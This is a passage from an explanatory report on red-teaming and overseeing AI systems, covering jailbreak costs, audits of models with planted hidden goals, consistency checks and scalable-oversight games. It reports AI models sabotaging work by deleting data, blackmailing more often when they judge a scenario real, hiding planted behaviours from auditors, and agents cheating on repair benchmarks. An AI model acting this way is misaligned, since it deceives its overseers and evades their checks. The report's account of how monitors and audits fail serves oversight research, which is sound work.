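Experienced attackers disagree about the prospects for defence. In December 2025, Davies thought that defenders were still a long way from withstanding dedicated adversaries. Adam Gleave, who worked on the Go attacks and now runs FAR.AI, had long been pessimistic about defences but had become relatively optimistic by the time of the leaderboard, according to the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. It attributes this change to reasoning models, monitors that read a model's reasoning or internal activity, and the strong results of OpenAI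 and Anthropic against weapons-related misuse. In a statement that 0DIN quotes, Anthropic says it suspects that no company can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

Even large improvements at the best companies may do little to stop someone who wants harmful help, because that person can choose the model. If several models are capable enough, the attacker only has to break the weakest. In July 2026 this could cost as little as $24, the price *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives for getting help with cyberattacks from Grok 4.5. In prompt injection, however, the attacker has to break whichever model the victim uses, so switching to a more resistant model gives the victim real protection.

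Strong safeguards on the most capable models mainly delay harmful use. UK AISI points out that the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so a dangerous ability eventually appears in models with weak safeguards or none. Until then, governments and others can prepare for the misuse those models will make possible.

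## Could overseers rely on weak attackers to check superhuman systems?

Weak attackers can help overseers find failures in a superhuman system, but only failures that someone can recognise, and they cannot show that no failures remain. An overseer who relies on weak attackers has to find an input that produces a failure, recognise the failure, and repair it without just shifting it to other inputs. The Go attacks are good evidence that a weaker party can find failures, but the evidence that overseers can recognise and repair them is much more mixed.

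### Finding a failure

A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but overseers can conclude little from a failed one. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw, and that a search would find such a flaw 40% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to 37.5% (0.3/0.8). For it to fall below 5%, the search would have to find such a flaw about 95% of the time. Overseers rarely know how likely their search is to find a flaw.

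Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, show how a failed search can mislead. They chose dangerous requests on which thousands of attempts against the target had all failed. Two existing methods of training an attacker also mostly found nothing. A new method got forbidden answers in all twelve combinations of request and target, with average success rates from under 1% to 61%. A developer who stopped after the earlier searches would have wrongly concluded that the target always refused these requests.

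Some failures are also too rare for a small test to reveal. If 10,000 random tests produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a much smaller test. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolate from the most dangerous queries. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* measures failure rates in altered versions of a model that fail often, then extrapolates to the original. This extrapolation relies on an empirical pattern that may not hold in other settings.

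### A lower bound on how often a model misbehaves

Transluce, which trained small jailbreaking models in 2025, developed a method for finding behaviours that ordinary tests rarely catch. The overseer describes a behaviour in words, and a trained attacker writes realistic prompts intended to cause it. The method then calculates a "propensity bound", a lower limit on how often and how strongly the model's responses show the behaviour.

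As Burzyński and colleagues explain, the method samples responses from an altered model that shows the behaviour more readily, then corrects for how likely the original model was to give those responses. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y to a prompt, q(y) the probability that the altered model does, and s(y) a score from 0 to 1 for how fully y shows the behaviour. If the altered model can produce every response that counts, then

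E_p[ s(y) ] = E_q[ s(y) · p(y)/q(y) ]

where E_p and E_q are averages over the original and altered models' responses. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

log E_p[ s(y) ] ≥ E_q[ log s(y) + log p(y) − log q(y) ]

The right-hand side is the kind of lower bound the method needs, and a researcher can estimate it without waiting for the original model to misbehave.

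Suppose only two responses count as the behaviour, and both score 1. The original model gives one of them once in 1,000 tries and the other once in 100,000, so its true rate is 0.101%. The altered model gives each half the time. The ratios p/q are 0.002 and 0.00002, and averaging their logarithms gives a bound of 0.02%. This bound is well below the true rate, but it shows that the behaviour occurs.

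Transluce used the bound to guide attackers against open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* profile of the organization, the attackers found previously unknown behaviours in the models, including encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

The bound applies to the attacker's prompts, not to everyday use. Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann says in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that these techniques do not show how likely the situations are in the real world. Transluce suggests measuring the behaviour in real users' conversations or building realistic simulated users.

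A low bound is not reassuring either, because the attacker may have found poor prompts. In the experiment by Burzyński and colleagues, one of the two methods that mostly failed used this bound as its reward. That method did much better when the attacker trained on several requests at once.

Overseers may also want to know how common a behaviour is across many scenarios, not just how bad it can get. Anthropic built a tool, Bloom, that generates scenarios and reports the share in which a model clearly shows a given behaviour. Anthropic used it to compare 16 leading models on four behaviours, including self-preservation, with tests that took only a few days to create.

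### Planting a problem to test the search

One way to test a search is to plant a problem in a model and see whether the search finds it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Marks, trentbrick and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic with three AI agents.

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Discover the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret | 13% of single runs; 42% when combining many runs |
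| Evaluation builder | Write a test that separates models with a given planted behaviour from models without it | 88% of runs |
| Red-teamer | Find planted behaviours without being told what they are | 7 of 10 behaviours |

The investigator could talk to the target, search its training data and use tools that examine its internal activity. The search and the tools were key to finding the hidden goal. Running many investigators helped because a single one tended to get stuck on its early guesses.

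*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up benchmark that covers far more models. It has 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country, across 56 models trained not to confess. With only ordinary conversation, an auditing agent identified the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools, which had another model write varied prompts, raised this above 50%. The scoring was generous, since the agent could submit up to ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

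The agent easily found behaviours that appeared in nearly every answer. It did much worse on behaviours that depended on context, such as giving relentlessly positive feedback only to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent often never saw such behaviour in ordinary conversation.

These success rates may not carry over to real flaws. Researchers deliberately train the planted behaviours into a model, whereas a real flaw may be subtler or of a kind nobody has thought to plant. Marks and colleagues also developed their investigator on the same hidden-goal model they used to test it, although they took steps to limit the effect.

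The results also do not show that a weak auditor can check a much stronger model. The main AuditBench targets were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, and Sheshadri and colleagues built their auditor with Anthropic's software for Claude agents. The auditor was therefore probably more capable than its targets, but it missed nearly half of the planted behaviours.

### Recognising the failure

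An overseer can easily recognise a lost game of Go or a plainly harmful answer, but noticing a subtle error in a long scientific argument may require much of the system's own ability.

Even an auditor that has the evidence can draw the wrong conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools reliably revealed a planted behaviour but did not help an auditing agent identify it. The agent underused the tools, followed false leads or treated the behaviour as incidental.

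*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test at Anthropic. The test included three versions of a Claude model trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and two benign models. Using an auditing agent's transcripts, a human researcher correctly classified all five models within two hours. The agent's own overall reports and scores flagged only one of the three saboteurs.

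The agent had almost always noted the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This is encouraging for weak overseers, because finding it took careful reading rather than superior ability. But the saboteurs were easy cases, since nobody had trained them to conceal the sabotage.

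### Checking for contradictions

An overseer can sometimes prove that a system has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. If a forecaster gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament but only a 40% chance of reaching the final, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turn this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then check whether the system's answers are related that way.

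They tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine. Playing the only legal move cannot change who should win, and neither can rotating a board with no pawns and no castling. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Across 200,000 pawnless positions, rotating or reflecting the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black that cut its own estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0%.

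Searching more deeply made Leela more consistent, but eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

An attacker can look for contradictions instead of wins, so neither it nor the overseer has to play chess well. When Fluri and colleagues replaced random positions with a search that favoured inconsistent ones, the share of positions with changes of more than 0.5 rose from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5%.

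The researchers also asked two language models to forecast future events. The table shows how often their answers strongly violated each rule.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
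| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In a legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them (5%), it denied bail, then granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

These language models are now old, and GPT-4 was already much more consistent than its predecessor on three of the four rules. Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complex checks, like the one based on Bayes' rule, could keep exposing failures as models improve.

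Fluri and colleagues warn that a system can still make errors when the checks find no contradictions. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question about probability would satisfy the rules on negation, rewording and Bayes' rule, but would be useless.

Someone also has to think of the right check. Wang and colleagues in effect ran a consistency check on KataGo when they broke a ring by changing a stone or two, but they knew to try this only because an attacker had already won by capturing rings.

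### Repairing the failure without moving it

Once an overseer has examples of a failure, training can often remove it without anyone understanding the cause. In Go, the rules determine the winner, so KataGo could learn from positions its developers might have played badly. For a language model, the overseer usually has to judge which answers to reward, so training can teach the model to produce errors that the overseer doesn't notice.

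A repair may also be too narrow. In Go, Tseng and colleagues' target learned to beat each attacker but then lost to the next. Fluri and colleagues saw a similar effect when they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. They used prompting as a simple stand-in for training, and they call the result only a small bit of evidence that fixing one kind of inconsistency need not fix others.

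Training can hide a problem from the test that revealed it. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, one group of models admitted its planted behaviour when asked directly about 51% of the time. After the most effective training, this fell to about 2%, but the models still had the behaviour. The researchers concealed it deliberately, but a developer could do the same by accident if they judged a repair by asking the model about the problem.

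Automating the repair adds another risk, because an AI agent could improve the benchmark score without fixing the underlying problem. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes agents that tried to fix ten measured failures in models. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some of the agents had built training data that imitated the benchmark.

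An overseer should therefore test a repaired system with a new attacker trained against it, and with checks that weren't used in the repair. This adds the work of finding a new attack to every repair.

### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) presents a general model of how oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a usually more capable opponent, called Houdini, which tries to defeat the Guard. Each has an Elo rating for its role, and the difference between the two ratings gives the Guard's chance of winning, by the same formula that *The Token Games* uses. Each model also has a separate rating for general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers.

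They assume that a model's rating in a role stays flat until it has enough general ability to understand the task. The rating then rises linearly with ability and levels off once further ability no longer helps. The slope may differ for the two roles, so greater ability can favour either the overseer or the system it oversees.

The researchers had language models play four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects programs for hidden sabotage. In Wargames, the Guard tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping. The table shows the predicted chance of successful oversight when the system is 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability.

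| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Helps both, but the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Helps the Guard, barely affects Houdini | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Helps Houdini more than the Guard | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Helps the Guard, barely affects Houdini | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The other figures are close to the 9.1% that the formula gives any player rated 400 points below its opponent.

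These predictions already allow for oversight in several steps, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Three steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed 73% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game, and success still generally declined as the overall gap grew.

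The figures come from straight lines fitted to the results, so they are less certain than their decimals imply. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis did not win significantly more than half their games against the weakest Guards, which is hard to reconcile with a predicted 10% for the Guard. More capable Houdinis were more likely to write a working backdoor, but no better at hiding one. The researchers acknowledge that their backdoors were simpler than real ones, and that a game about escaping is very different from a real escape.

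A specialist overseer could do better than these predictions. Engels and colleagues prompted ordinary models to play both roles, so the results are weak evidence of how a trained Guard would perform. By their formula, an extra 400 points in the Guard's role would raise a 10% chance of success to about 53%, even if its general ability stayed the same. The small language-model attackers show that training can produce large gains in one narrow skill. It is less clear that training could help as much with recognising subtle errors, which may depend more on general ability.

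### Targets that recognise a test

A language model may behave well during a test and badly afterwards. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 could resort to blackmail in a fictional scenario. It did so in 55.1% of cases where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of cases where it concluded that it was being tested. The scenarios may have differed in other ways, so its belief about being tested may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on a good test result.

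KataGo does not hide its failures, so the Go results do not show how a weak attacker would fare against a system that does. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the saboteurs in the blind test were not a serious test of this either.

Overseers can respond by making tests more realistic and by looking at more than the model's behaviour. One saboteur refused an unauthorised request after considering whether it was being tested. Its action looked safe, but its written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

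Examining a model's internal activity may help when its reasoning does not reveal the problem. In one group of AuditBench models, a tool that answers questions about this activity raised detection of hidden opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. Across the whole benchmark, however, such tools did worse than tools that wrote more varied prompts.

### Shared blind spots

An attacker or judge may miss a failure because it has the same weakness as the target. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models will agree often by chance, so they started from a measure that corrects for this:

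k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions. If they instead agree on 91%, k is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for whether models choose the same wrong answer and how probable they consider it.

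Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Models acting as judges also favoured models that resembled them. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. This preference remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

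Self-play is the extreme case of shared blind spots, but Wang and colleagues' attacker did not need to judge rings correctly to beat KataGo, because it learned from the final score which moves worked. Shared blind spots are therefore more dangerous in a judge than in an attacker, provided that a program or a set of rules can verify the attacker's success.

A weaker overseer may even help if its mistakes differ from those of the stronger system. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more when the two were less alike. These results are correlations from fairly simple tests, so they do not show that making an overseer different would improve its judgement. A different design may not be enough to produce different mistakes. Goel and colleagues saw little sign that an alternative kind of network made models' errors more varied,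 and in Go a transformer had the same weakness to rings of stones as KataGo.

### The same tools in other hands

A program that finds failures for an overseer can also find them for anyone else who runs it. If an attack leaks, others can use it without doing the hard work of finding it.

However, a developer who finds the attack first can repair the system before releasing it. Overseers can keep successful attacks private and use access that outsiders lack, such as a model's training data or unreleased weights. They can also search for harmless stand-ins, as Kurakin and colleagues did when they planted innocuous instructions instead of dangerous ones. These measures don't protect a model whose weights people have already downloaded, because its developer can't repair their copies.
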